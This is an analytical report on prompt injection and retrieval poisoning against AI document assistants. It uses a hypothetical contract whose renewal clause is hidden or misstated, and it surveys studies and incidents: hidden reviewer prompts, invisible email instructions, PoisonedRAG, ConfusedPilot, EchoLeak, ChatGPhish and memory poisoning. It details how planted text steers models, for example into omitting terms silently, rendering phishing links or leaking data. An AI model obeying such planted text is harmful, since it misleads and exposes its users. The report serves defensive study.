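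Better field evidence comes from the organisers of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. They hid text in the manuscripts they sent to reviewers, telling any language model to include particular phrases in its review, and then searched the completed reviews for those phrases. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the method caught hundreds of reviewers. Ma and colleagues report that 398 of them had their own papers rejected by the conference.

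These reviewers were real users who chose their own chatbots, and they apparently did not notice that a hidden instruction had altered the text they submitted. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a chatbot that ignored the instruction. The case also involves an inserted phrase, which is easier to produce and detect than a missing clause.

Ma and colleagues measured how often the same kind of trap worked in more than 17,844 cases, using seven commercial chatbot set-ups and manuscripts from 12 conferences and journals. Hidden instructions to refuse the review or display a warning worked in up to 76% of cases, and hidden instructions to include marker phrases worked in up to 84%. The purpose was defensive, but a supplier could exploit the same weakness.

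Torrielli and colleagues tested hidden text that an author might insert, as well as text an organiser might insert. According to Search Engine Journal, the version of their study published in *Scientometrics* in July 2026 used 100 real papers and two chatbots, ChatGPT and Gemini. The team tested five families of instruction in three positions, repeated each run five times, and collected 42,000 outputs. Instructions to write a positive review, refuse the task, or send the reader to an outside link each succeeded more than 98% of the time on both chatbots. An instruction to insert an invisible watermark succeeded 94% of the time on ChatGPT and 88% on Gemini.

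The team's earlier preprint reported 5,600 runs and lower success rates, 78% for ChatGPT and 86% for Gemini. It used manuscripts from before November 2022, when high-capability chatbots were not yet widely available. The increase in the later version suggests that a success rate depends heavily on the mix of instructions the testers chose. It doesn't show that the chatbots became easier to steer, because the two versions used different numbers of runs and reported their results differently.

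Both versions mainly concern how hidden text can sway a model's judgements or add material to its output. There is less evidence about omissions. *Invisible Text Injection*, an experiment on medical peer review, found that hidden text raised the models' acceptance rate from 0% to nearly 100% and also made them much worse at detecting scientific flaws. A missed flaw is like a missing renewal clause because the reader of the review would have no reason to look for it.

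The clearest demonstration of insertion and omission together used email. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that researchers at Forcepoint, another security company, sent a summariser a message containing invisible text. The summariser received 1,009 characters, of which the recipient could see 537. The other 472 contained instructions to summarise the hidden text, ignore the visible message, and mention neither the instructions nor the real content. The summaries contained only the false information and gave no sign that anything was missing. The only visible trace in the email was extra white space above the sign-off, similar to the white space that exposed the Connecticut motion.

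Ben Gibney of Forcepoint said the test proved that the attack works reliably in production conditions. The test supports a narrower claim, because the team used a single summariser, isolated in a laboratory and without safeguards, and ReversingLabs's account omits the model and the number of trials. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs OWASP's project on generative AI security, called the test a good educational demonstration but said he had not seen evidence that such attacks had become routine. He also pointed out that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had used email and documents to demonstrate indirect injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024. Copilot resembles the buyer's assistant more than the laboratory summariser does, though Microsoft may have changed Copilot since then.

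Even when a model follows a hidden instruction, the final decision may not change. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were about equally good and few of them used it. The benefit collapsed when many did. Hidden praise would therefore help a supplier most when the competing bids are similar and no other supplier uses it.

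### Failed attacks and mixed results

Hidden instructions also fail, sometimes on the same products that followed them elsewhere. According to *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, a Russian-language report by The Insider, the news outlet 404 Media uploaded the Connecticut motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and the chatbot ruled against the motion. ChatGPT did not mention the hidden instructions until the journalists asked about them. It then replied that it had noticed and ignored them, and that they were a reason to doubt the filer's good faith. This was one trial of one clumsily worded instruction, and a chatbot's account of its own processing is weak evidence of what happened.

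In informal tests by lawyers, some models quickly identified the hidden text and warned about it, but others did not, according to Masnick and Moody of the technology site Techdirt. Cursor, a Dutch university's news site, tested chatbots on one of the affected preprints for its article *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*. Perplexity gave the preprint a glowing review and repeated its hidden wording. ChatGPT recognised the preprint from news coverage and called the hidden text a serious breach of integrity, but it became far more enthusiastic after a small change to the wording. A refusal may therefore reflect a model's familiarity with a well-known example more than any general resistance to hidden instructions.

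Published success rates for hidden instructions range from under 1% on structured web pages to over 98% on manuscripts, partly because the testers used different kinds of instruction. Many of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web told the model to abandon its task and do something unrelated, such as return random numbers or tell a story. A hidden request for a favourable review leaves the user's task in place and changes only the result. A model might find such a request harder to separate from the legitimate one, although the studies also differed in their models, file formats and measures of success. The supplier's request to leave out the renewal clause is closer to the review case, so the low rates for web pages offer the buyer little reassurance. The high rates for peer review do not apply directly either, because summarising a contract calls for less opinion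 than reviewing a manuscript.

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes a small experiment with two versions of an algebra quiz. They looked identical on the page, with five numbered problems and an optional challenge, but the text layer of one also contained a sixth problem and several requests addressed to AI systems. One request asked the model to identify its provider and version, and another involved a cryptographic signature. Howard gave both versions to the AI assistants Claude and Codex, using a fresh session each time, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

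Neither assistant visibly complied with the requests addressed to AI systems, but both correctly solved the sixth problem and stated that it was in the text layer but missing from the visible quiz. Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes to AI systems as content, not as instructions. Each assistant was run only once on each version, for a total of four answer sheets, and Howard makes no claim about how often this would happen.

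The disclosure meant that a teacher could cross out the extra answer. Without the disclosure, the answer sheet would have kept an answer to a problem that no student had received, even though the assistants had resisted the more obvious attempts to direct them. The assistants answered the sixth problem because it looked like ordinary quiz content. A supplier could likewise hide an extra clause that looked like the rest of the contract, and an assistant that ignored all the hidden instructions might still report the clause as one of the terms.

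## Planted content that contains no instructions

Suppose the buyer has signed the contract, and the supplier has hidden nothing in it. The supplier then uploads a one-page note called "Summary of key terms" to the shared library that gives the notice period as 30 days. An employee later asks the assistant how much notice the buyer must give to stop the renewal. The assistant finds the note and answers "30 days". If the buyer acts on this, its notice will arrive five months late.

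Every sentence in the supplier's note is an ordinary statement about a contract, so a filter that looks for instructions has nothing to remove. The note contains no hidden text, so comparing its text layer with the page would not help. The answer agrees with a file in the library, but it lacks integrity because the note is not an authorised source for what the signed contract requires.

Planted content can also be true but slanted. The supplier could upload a dozen accurate accounts of deliveries that went well, and an answer about the supplier's reliability might draw on those and miss the buyer's log of late deliveries. Both tactics depend on the assistant searching a collection. If the employee selects the contract itself and asks for a summary, the model never receives the note.

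### Training data, old versions and instructions

In training-data poisoning, an attacker alters the data a model learns from. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence for retrieval systems, distinguishes this from poisoning at the retrieval stage, which requires only access to the collection. The supplier needs only an upload link. Retrieval poisoning is also easier to undo, since deleting the note and its index entry removes the false statement, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining. However, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, consider attacks through documents easier to mount and harder to trace than attacks on training.

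An outdated version of the contract can produce the same wrong answer without anyone intending to mislead. An early draft might give 30 days because the parties had not yet agreed on 180, but the draft is in the contract's version history, so the system can mark it as superseded. The supplier's note is not in that history, and the supplier chose which fact to misstate.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) found that planting false statements worked about as well as planting instructions. The study used three public sets of questions: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which draw on Wikipedia, and MS MARCO, which draws on web pages. It planted five texts for each question. Texts that only stated a false answer steered 69%, 100% and 57% of answers on the three sets, respectively. Texts that instructed the model to give the false answer, and also contained the question to help a search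 find them, steered 62%, 93% and 71%.

### Retrieval and reliance

A planted passage steers an answer only if the search retrieves it and the model then relies on it. Zou and colleagues derived these two conditions from a formal description of the attack.

Retrieval usually depends on vectors. A program called an embedding model converts the question into a vector **q** and each passage into a vector **p**. The software then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, often with cosine similarity:

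sim(**q**, **p**) = (**q** · **p**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means the passage resembles the question more. The software gives the model the *k* highest-scoring passages, a step known as top-*k* selection. A planted passage reaches the model if fewer than *k* authentic passages score above it.

In a hypothetical case, *k* is 5 and the five best authentic passages score 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74. The supplier's note scores 0.86, so it ranks first and the passage at 0.74 drops out. Any score above 0.74 would have got the note in. The passage that drops out might be clause 14, because formal legal drafting often shares few words with an employee's question. The model would then receive the false notice period without the true one.

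Employees phrase questions differently, so the note will not always reach the top five. If retrieval succeeds in 90% of queries, and the model relies on the note in 60% of those, then

P(steered) = P(retrieved) × P(relied on, if retrieved) = 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54

The note steers 54% of answers. Halving either rate would halve the result.

A paper may count a planted passage as retrieved even when it ranks too low for the model to receive it, which can understate how often the model relies on the planted passages it does receive. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reports that a planted passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions and steered 57.5% of answers. But the model received only the top five passages, which included the planted one for 76.8% of questions. These figures imply that the model relied on the planted passage in about 75% of the cases where it received it (57.5 / 76.8).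 Using the top-ten figure instead would give 68%.

### How *k*, competition and permissions change the result

Zou and colleagues measured reliance directly by fixing the number of planted texts among the five that the model received.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
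| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single false text among four genuine ones still steered about half the answers. Raising *k* increases retrieval of a planted text but reduces the model's reliance on it. To illustrate with invented percentages, if *k* were 1, the supplier's note might rank first in only 70% of queries, but the model might then rely on it 95% of the time because it would have nothing else to read, so the note would steer about 67% of answers. With *k* at 20, retrieval might rise to 98% and reliance fall to 30%, so the note would steer about 29%. Zou and colleagues did find that success fell once *k* exceeded the number of planted texts, and that an attacker could recover much of the loss by planting more texts, which is easy for anyone with an upload link.

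Authentic passages can also keep a planted one from being retrieved. If five of them scored above 0.86, the note would never reach the model. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured this competition by the similarity of the fifth-best authentic passage. It averaged about 0.64 in a medical collection where their planted texts were always retrieved. In MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 when the planted text was retrieved and reached up to 0.82 when it was not. Collection size made no visible difference; a collection of 5.4 million documents was about as easy to attack as one of 36,000.

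Qian did find an effect of size. As a test collection grew from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the top-ten rate fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and the share of steered answers fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. The two results are compatible if size matters only because a larger collection may contain more passages on the same subject. Qian enlarged one collection with more Wikipedia text, while Chang and colleagues compared collections on different subjects. If only three of a buyer's million files mention this contract's notice period, the size of its library would offer little protection against the supplier's note.

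Other ways of ranking can make retrieval harder to manipulate. Qian combined vector search with keyword matching and added a reranker, a second model that reads each candidate passage together with the question and reorders the list. The planted passage then ranked in the top five 54.7% of the time, down from 76.8%, and steering fell from 57.5% to 41.5%. When Qian tuned the planted passages against the same type of reranker, steering rose only slightly, to 44.1%. Chang and colleagues did not test keyword matching or reranking.

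Permissions can help or hinder the supplier. If only two people can open the folder that holds the note, the note cannot affect anyone else's answers. But permissions also remove authentic passages from a search. Perhaps only the legal department can open the signed contract, while everyone in purchasing can open the shared library. When a purchasing employee asks about the notice period, the search then has few other relevant passages to return. If retrieval rose to 100% and reliance to 80%, the note would steer 80% of that employee's answers, up from 54%. Restricting who may add files to a widely read library avoids this problem, though it is less convenient for suppliers.

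### What the main studies measured

All four studies below assume that the attacker can add text to the collection, which is a modest assumption for a document management system that accepts suppliers' uploads and indexes email. The studies differ more in what the attacker must also know.

| Study | Collection | Planted texts | Models | Answers steered without an instruction | Knowledge assumed |
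|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts | 5 per question | Eight, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 88–99% | The question |
| RoyChowdhury and colleagues | SharePoint files, 100–500 of them relevant | 1–50 in the timing tests | Microsoft 365 Copilot | None in the one example given | The topic |
| Chang and colleagues, false statements only | The same three as Zou and colleagues | 1 per question | Llama-2-7B | 31–66% | The question; for tuned texts, also use of the embedding model |
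| Qian | 361,000 and 8.8 million passages | 1 per question | Four, including GPT-3.5-Turbo | 49–58% | The question and the embedding model's internals |

Zou and colleagues built each planted text from a part that matched the question and a part that stated the false answer. Their highest success rates come from a set-up that favours the attacker, in which five planted texts can fill all five places and leave the model no genuine passage. The 44–54% rate for a single planted text among five is a better guide to the supplier's note. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adopted the harder condition and limited the attacker to one text per question, which makes an attack easier to carry out and harder to notice. When Qian repeated Zou and colleagues' method with one text, a smaller collection and a stricter test of success, the success rate on Natural Questions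 fell from 97% to 48.2%.

ConfusedPilot is the only one of the four to test a commercial document assistant. In its example, an employee of a fictional company writes a false report of falling sales, and an executive then asks Copilot about sales. Copilot presents both the false report and the genuine one, with links. RoyChowdhury and colleagues counted this as a failed attack because the executive would probably become suspicious. However, the printed answer puts the genuine revenue figures beside the false report's downward trend. This may be an error in the paper, or Copilot may have blended the two documents.

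The attack succeeded after the employee added a sentence claiming that the report took precedence over all other documents. In other versions, the employee claimed that the report was the most recent and that everything else was out of date. Such a sentence counts as prompt injection under the definition used here because it directs the model's choice of sources, even though it can look like a plain statement of fact. The study's only evidence on planted content alone is therefore one failed example from 2024. The team reported how long the attacks took to work but not how often they worked. It also found that a false report continued to affect answers for about 42 seconds after deletion, and that false text continued to affect them for about 74 seconds after removal from a file that remained in the system.

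Chang and colleagues' study, published in January 2026, is best known for its tests of planted text that contains instructions. In those tests, a short string of words, tuned by an automated search, brought the planted text into the top five for nearly every question in most of 11 collections. When the team tested the attack's effects, one planted email caused a group of AI agents running on GPT-4o to leak a user's login keys in up to 80% of trials.

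The only test of false statements without instructions is in an appendix. A plain, untuned false text reached the top five retrieved results for 56% of Natural Questions, 46% of MS MARCO and 100% of HotpotQA questions. The model gave the false answer to 31%, 32% and 66% of the questions, compared with 3–7% when no text was planted. Dividing those three rates by the retrieval rates gives reliance rates of roughly 55%, 70% and 66%, close to the 60% in the invented case.

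These results differ sharply from those for untuned instructions, which never reached the top five in any of the 11 collections. A false statement about notice periods is much more similar to a question about notice periods than an instruction to ignore other sources is, because it shares the question's subject. The supplier might therefore need no technical skill to get the note to the model. Tuning would still help in some collections. It raised steering from 32% to between 44% and 54% on MS MARCO but made almost no difference on HotpotQA.

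Qian tested a more careful attack, in which software rewrote a genuine passage, keeping it similar to the question, and then added a fluent false claim. Ten annotators flagged 14.7% of these passages as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine ones, but the sample was too small to show whether the difference was real. The steering rates, including the 57.5%, may be somewhat inflated, because the test still counted 21.3% of answers as steered when Qian left the false claim out of the planted passage.

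An attacker does not need to predict an employee's exact words. After planting their texts, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question, and between 79% and 93% of responses still gave the false answer. Questions about contracts are also easy to anticipate, because buyers nearly always want to know the price, expiry date and notice period.

Both 2026 results on false statements come from models that are several generations old, and current models might be better at noticing that two passages disagree. The tests also used short factual questions, and Qian notes that they do not cover writing long summaries or extracting fields from documents.

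### When sources conflict

If the search retrieves both clause 14 and the supplier's note, the model receives two notice periods and might report either one, both, or a mixture. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 received a genuine passage about a Christmas carol alongside a false one and named the right author, possibly because it already knew the answer. Qian found that models often rejected planted claims about well-established facts such as the speed of light. These rejections accounted for about 18% of the failed attacks. A model is unlikely to have learned this buyer's notice period in training, so a private contract lacks this protection.

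The organisation should decide in advance which source settles each kind of question. The signed contract and its approved amendments would settle what the contract requires, and the buyer's own logs would settle whether deliveries arrived late. A document management system already holds much of the information needed to apply such a rule, including each file's record status, version and uploader. The software should attach these details to each passage it gives the model, and should take them from the system's own fields rather than the file's text, because the supplier can write anything in the text.

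When the authoritative source is available, the assistant should answer from it and mention any document that materially disagrees. For example, it could report that clause 14 of the signed contract requires 180 days' notice and that a note uploaded by the supplier gives 30. When it has no authoritative source, it should attribute each claim to its document and leave the question open. If the purchasing employee cannot open the signed contract, the assistant should at least say that its answer comes from an unapproved note from the supplier.

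The assistant can report a disagreement only if both passages reach the model, and top-*k* selection does not ensure that. For questions about contract terms, the software could search the signed contracts first and always include the best passage from them, whatever its rank in the whole library. In the invented case, this would have kept clause 14 in the prompt.

Ordinary document libraries are full of disagreements between drafts, emails and old versions. An assistant that reported all of them would write long answers, and readers would soon skip the warnings. But if it silently followed the authoritative source every time, nobody would learn that the supplier had uploaded a false note. A sensible compromise is to leave out differences that the version history explains and report those that come from an outsider's file and would change what the reader does.

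Some systems might instead prefer the newest document, which works reasonably well among approved versions of the same record. Across a whole library, this rule would favour the supplier. A signed contract keeps its original date while it is in force, so almost any note about it will be newer, and the supplier could upload a fresh copy of its own note every month. Dates written inside a file are even less reliable, because they are only the author's claims.

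Similarity to the question is no better as a measure of authority. In one test by Zou and colleagues, each planted text only repeated the question, and the search retrieved these texts every time even though they contained no answer. Honest documents can have the same effect, because a plain-language guide will often resemble an employee's question more closely than the clause it explains does. Methods that have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers also need a trustworthy set of passages, since someone who can upload one false note can usually upload several.

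A rule based on record status depends on who can set that status. If anyone who uploads a file can also mark it as approved, the supplier can give the note the same status as the signed contract.

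## What a steered output does once it is displayed or saved

If the employee notices that a summary omits the renewal term and checks the contract, the supplier has gained nothing. A steered output does more harm when the application turns part of it into a link or a login box, when the system saves it in a field that other software acts on, or when a later search retrieves it as a source.

### On screen

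Models usually write their answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and images. The application then converts, or renders, the Markdown into a formatted page. Some applications also render HTML, the code behind web pages. Once rendered, a link from a supplier's file appears in the same frame and typeface as the assistant's own words, so the reader has little reason to suspect that an outsider chose where it leads.

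*Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes an extreme case in Vincent AI, vLex's legal research assistant. The law firm Jones Walker dates the test to December 2025. PromptArmor hid white text at the bottom of a document of the kind a lawyer might find online. The text looked like a witness quotation but contained HTML. When the user asked for a list of direct quotes, Vincent included the false one, and the user's browser treated the HTML as part of Vincent's own page. The browser then covered the chat with a website PromptArmor controlled, which imitated vLex's login screen and recorded whatever the user typed.

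Under the definitions used here, the hidden quotation was planted content, although PromptArmor calls this prompt injection. The quotation did not tell the model to do anything, and Vincent did what the user asked. The more serious fault was in the application, which ran quoted text as code. It would also have run the quotation in black type, although the user might then have noticed it.

PromptArmor also found that Vincent's output could run scripts in the user's browser. Because vLex stored the chats, a script could run again every time somebody opened the conversation, and it could have stolen the token that keeps a user logged in. PromptArmor did not find a way to run code on vLex's servers or to reach other customers' data. vLex fixed the flaws before PromptArmor published them. PromptArmor advised customers to limit who can see collections that contain untrusted documents, and to ban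 uploads from unverified internet sources. Such a ban would not block contracts that the buyer has to accept from a known supplier.

The second case, *ChatGPhish*, did involve instructions. The security company Permiso added them to a web page, opened the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT wrote an ordinary summary, followed by a false notice about a new device on the user's account, with a working link. Nothing on the screen indicated that the notice came from the web page. In another version the notice contained a QR code, which a victim would scan with a phone, avoiding the link checks on an office computer. ChatGPT's website also loaded outside images automatically, so the attacker's server learned the reader's network address, browser and time of reading even if the reader clicked nothing. Permiso got the same behaviour from a page on the code-sharing site GitHub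 and from one it hosted itself, but it gives no success rate.

Permiso reported the issue to OpenAI on 29 April 2026. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the problem. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which OpenAI first marked as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso's timeline ends with publication on 29 May and records no fix.

An employee who typed a password into a fake login screen can change the password but cannot take back anything the intruder has already read. The safest remedy is for the application to display HTML from a model as plain characters, refuse to load outside images, and show the real address of every link. Vincent's user would then have seen a line of stray code in a list of quotations. These measures would not help with a false notice period, because it needs no special formatting.

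Rendering can also leak data. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2025-32711, that let an outsider extract an organisation's data by sending one crafted email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack required no specific user action. The security company Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. Planted instructions cause the model to find private data and write it into the address of a link. The data reaches the attacker's server when someone opens the link, or without a click if the application loads an image from such an address.

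Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft classified EchoLeak as an information disclosure flaw. Such a flaw can expose confidential data even if every sentence in the visible answer is true, while an answer with the wrong notice period may leak nothing. Blocking requests to outside servers would prevent the leak but would not restore clause 14 to the summary. An organisation can correct a false answer once somebody notices it, but it cannot recall data that an outsider has copied.

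### In the record

Other software can act on an answer that SharePoint's autofill feature has saved in a column, even though the answer cannot run a process by itself. Microsoft says an organisation can index the column, use it to trigger a workflow, or make it a criterion for setting a protection label.

People review these answers mainly when they set up the column. In the preview version described in Microsoft's *Create autofill columns*, a user can test an edited question on up to 10 files before saving it. After that, the model processes new uploads, including those from people without a Copilot licence. Microsoft advises users to check the results, but its procedure does not require anyone to approve individual values. A supplier with an upload link can therefore make the system fill in a field in the buyer's records without any employee asking a question.

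Suppose the buyer saves a final contract that runs until 31 December 2027. Clause 14 requires 180 days' notice to prevent a three-year renewal, so the buyer must give notice by 4 July 2027. A workflow reads the expiry date from a column and should email the contract manager 30 days before the notice deadline, on 4 June 2027. But hidden text in the file led the model to record the expiry date as 31 December 2028. The workflow therefore sends the reminder on 4 June 2028, five months after the contract has renewed.

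In this example, the contract manager received no email in June 2027, and nobody read a false statement. The manager would also receive no email if no contract were due for renewal. Correcting the date before the deadline would fix the problem, but correcting it afterwards would not restore the right to give notice. According to Microsoft's *Automate workflows in a SharePoint document library*, SharePoint's AI features cannot yet build rules that run as a date approaches, so the buyer would have to set up this reminder another way.

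**A retention label that brings deletion forward.** A retention label is a tag that tells the system how long to keep a file and what to do with it afterwards. The manufacturer in Microsoft's *Use retention labels to manage the lifecycle of documents stored in SharePoint* records each file's type in a column called Doc Type. It keeps product agreements for 10 years after production stops and then reviews them. It deletes all other types of document, apart from specifications and user manuals, once they have gone three years without modification. Microsoft does not say that a model fills in Doc Type, but a buyer could make it an autofill column. The contract might then disappear as follows:

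1. On 1 March 2026 the buyer saves the contract, and hidden text leads the model to enter "Other" as its type.
2. The labelling policy searches for final documents of the type "Agreement". It does not find the contract, which therefore gets no retention label.
3. By 1 March 2029 nobody has modified the contract for three years, and the deletion policy moves it to the recycle bin.
4. The system deletes it permanently 93 days later, on 2 June 2029.

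The renewed contract runs until the end of 2030, so the buyer loses its signed copy nearly 19 months before the term ends. An employee who noticed in time could restore the file from the recycle bin. But according to Microsoft's *Explain retention in SharePoint Online and OneDrive*, the system does not index the bin, so a lawyer searching for evidence would not find the contract there and could not place a hold on it.

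Other settings might prevent this. Microsoft normally gives retention priority over deletion and applies the longest retention period. If a separate policy kept everything in the contracts library for 10 years, or if the contract were under a legal hold, it would survive whatever the model wrote in Doc Type. A fixed minimum period is a good protection because it doesn't depend on the model, although the buyer would also have to keep some brochures for 10 years.

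The order of priority is less helpful when both settings delete files without requiring anyone to keep them until then. A deletion date from a label overrides one from a policy, so if the library's policy deletes files after 10 years and the model wrongly applies a label that deletes them after three, the file is deleted after three years. This can happen without a Doc Type column, because Microsoft lets customers of Syntex, its document-processing service, attach a retention label to a model, which then applies the label to the documents it identifies.

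Files that already have a retention label are safer, because neither a Syntex model nor an automatic labelling policy can replace it. A workflow in Power Automate, Microsoft's automation tool, can replace an ordinary retention label, but labels that mark a file as a record never change automatically during their retention period. New files without labels, which include most suppliers' uploads, are therefore the most exposed.

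Sensitivity labels control who may read a file and how people may use it, so a label that is too weak could expose the buyer's confidential prices, and one that is too strong could hide a source from the assistant. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Auto-Label Policies to Protect Old Files from Copilot* (2025) describes a set-up in which Copilot cannot see files labelled Confidential. If the supplier's hidden text caused a model to give the contract that label, colleagues who asked about the notice period would get answers that omit clause 14 and perhaps include the supplier's false note instead.

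In 2026, Microsoft extended to SharePoint files an option that lets automatic labelling override any lower-priority sensitivity label, including one that an employee chose. Microsoft says Syntex models, by contrast, don't change manually applied labels.

There appears to be no public case of anyone steering automatically written metadata in a named document management product. The nearest is *Direct Prompt Injection in Document AI*, in which a tester writing as prasannakumar018 reports that an unnamed document-extraction platform had switched off its input checks, so a user's text could override the developer's prompt. This account is unconfirmed, and it concerns requests typed by users, not text in a supplier's file. The steps in the examples above come from vendors' descriptions of how their products work, which do not show how often a real attack would succeed. The lack of reported cases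 is only weak reassurance, because a wrong expiry date looks the same whether a supplier caused it or the model misread the page.

### In later answers

Vendors intend assistants to use this metadata. Office 365 for IT Pros' *SharePoint Knowledge Agent Available in Preview* (2025) describes an option that adds three columns of AI-written metadata to make a library easier for Copilot to process. Microsoft claims in a slide deck that AI reasons more efficiently and accurately over content with metadata. This is plausible when the metadata is correct, but if a steered output has made it wrong, that one output can affect many later answers.

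A saved summary, like other plain-language documents, may rank above clause 14 in a search. If a manager asks which contracts renew automatically next year, an assistant that searches summaries will miss the supplier's contract because its summary does not mention renewal. This can happen even if the manager has never opened the supplier's file.

Saving a model's output as metadata also makes it less safe to resolve conflicts between sources by trusting the system's own fields over claims inside a file. Zhu (2026), in *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, studies retrieved text that imitates metadata or signs of authority without giving any command, and concludes that "document-authored labels are data, not policy". But if a supplier writes "approved final version" at the top of a note and a model fills in the status field from it, the supplier's claim ends up in a genuine system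 field. The software needs to record who or what wrote each value, and should give a model's value no more authority than the file it came from.

Copies of a steered output can also look like independent confirmation. Suppose the assistant saves a summary with the wrong notice period, an employee pastes the figure into a briefing, and a colleague copies it into the contract register. A later search finds three documents that agree and perhaps one clause that doesn't. Neither the model nor a reader can tell from the wording that all three documents come from a single steered output, and the phrase "according to the supplier's note" has probably disappeared by then.

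Supplied text can also influence later conversations, because many assistants save facts and preferences about a user and reuse them. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using this feature to promote themselves, a practice it named "AI Recommendation Poisoning". They put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Because an outsider wrote the prompt, this is indirect prompt injection by NIST's test, even though the user clicked the button.

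Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools generate the buttons, which helps explain how quickly the practice spread.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the preference, or how many recommendations changed as a result. Microsoft says effectiveness differed between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. The attempts it counted used links rather than files, but Microsoft names hidden instructions in documents and emails as another way to alter memory, so a supplier could try the same thing in a contract. If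 it worked, the employee might ask the assistant to compare bids months later and get an answer that favoured the supplier, even with none of the supplier's files in the prompt.

Copilot users can view their saved memories in the settings and delete any they don't recognise. Deleting an entry stops it from influencing new answers but does not change a recommendation that someone has already followed.

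### Why deleting the file is not enough

When the buyer discovers the hidden line, they can delete the contract file or ask for a clean one, but neither changes text that the assistant has already produced from the file and that people or software have stored elsewhere. Deletion removes the file from view and, once the index updates, from searches. Each stored copy of that text is a separate item with its own location, permissions and retention period.

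| Where the steered output went | After someone deletes the contract | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A column beside the contract | It goes with the file | Nothing further, unless other software copied the value |
| A register, calendar or email | It stays | Somebody edits the entry or tells the recipients |
| A summary saved as its own file | It stays searchable | Somebody deletes or rewrites it |
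| A stored chat | It stays, under the retention rules for chats | The user deletes it, though the system may keep a hidden copy |
| The assistant's memory | It stays | The user deletes the entry |

Replacing the file can also leave the error in place. According to Microsoft's overview, autofill columns pick up changes to a document only if a user manually reprocesses it. If the supplier uploads a clean version of the contract over the old one, anyone who opens the file will see the right expiry date, but the column will still contain the wrong one, and the reminder will still use it.

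When retention rules require an organisation to keep Copilot chats, Microsoft stores copies in a hidden mailbox folder, separately from the files they discuss, and keeps them even if the user deletes the chats. These copies can help investigators reconstruct what the assistant told people, but they also mean that the organisation may be unable to erase every copy of a false answer. A more realistic aim is to stop people and software from relying on it. That requires finding the copies first, which is hard without provenance records.

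### When an agent acts on the output

An agent is software in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as moving a file or sending an email. Microsoft describes a SharePoint assistant that can rename files, sort them into folders, move or copy them, and create rules for business automations. Another Microsoft deck adds managing approvals to this list. Box's *Protecting AI agents against prompt injection* warns that planted text can take over an agent's actions.

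Microsoft's *Automate workflows in a library* says that Copilot in SharePoint does not run workflows by itself, and that it moves, renames or deletes files only if somebody has configured a workflow to do so. This limits what a single answer can do. The protection is weaker once a workflow exists, because the person who set it up approved the general rule and will not see each value that triggers it.

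Suppose the buyer sends contracts with automatic renewal to the legal department and lets a purchasing manager approve the rest. An agent reads the supplier's contract, follows the hidden line, and records that the contract has no renewal term. The workflow then sends the contract to the purchasing manager, and the legal department never learns of it. The manager sees that the contract has passed the renewal check and signs it. The audit trail records a normal approval because the manager did approve the contract and the workflow followed its rule.

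How much the buyer can undo depends on the action. An employee can move a misplaced file back and cancel an approval that nobody has acted on. Once the buyer has sent the signed contract to the supplier, correcting the agent's entry does not cancel the agreement, and the buyer may have to negotiate or go to court. A sensible design would let agents take actions that are easy to reverse, such as sorting files into folders, and require a person to confirm anything that signs, pays, deletes or sends material outside the organisation. The confirmation should show clause 14 itself, because a manager who sees only the agent's summary would have only the steered output to judge by.

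A steered summary leaves the stored files unchanged, so the most direct threat to them is editing. An agent with permission to edit could follow a hidden request to "tidy" the buyer's own contract template and weaken its notice clause. The system would save the result as a new version by an authorised account, with a hash that matches the altered text. The version history would still contain the old wording, but employees would use the latest version for every new contract until someone compared the two.

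## What each defence guarantees about the text of an answer

Most published defences against prompt injection try to stop an agent from taking actions its user did not request, such as emailing a file to a stranger. A defence that blocks every unwanted email can still let through a summary that omits clause 14, even though the buyer's employee needs the summary to include it. The buyer can therefore learn little about a defence's effect on wording from its effect on actions.

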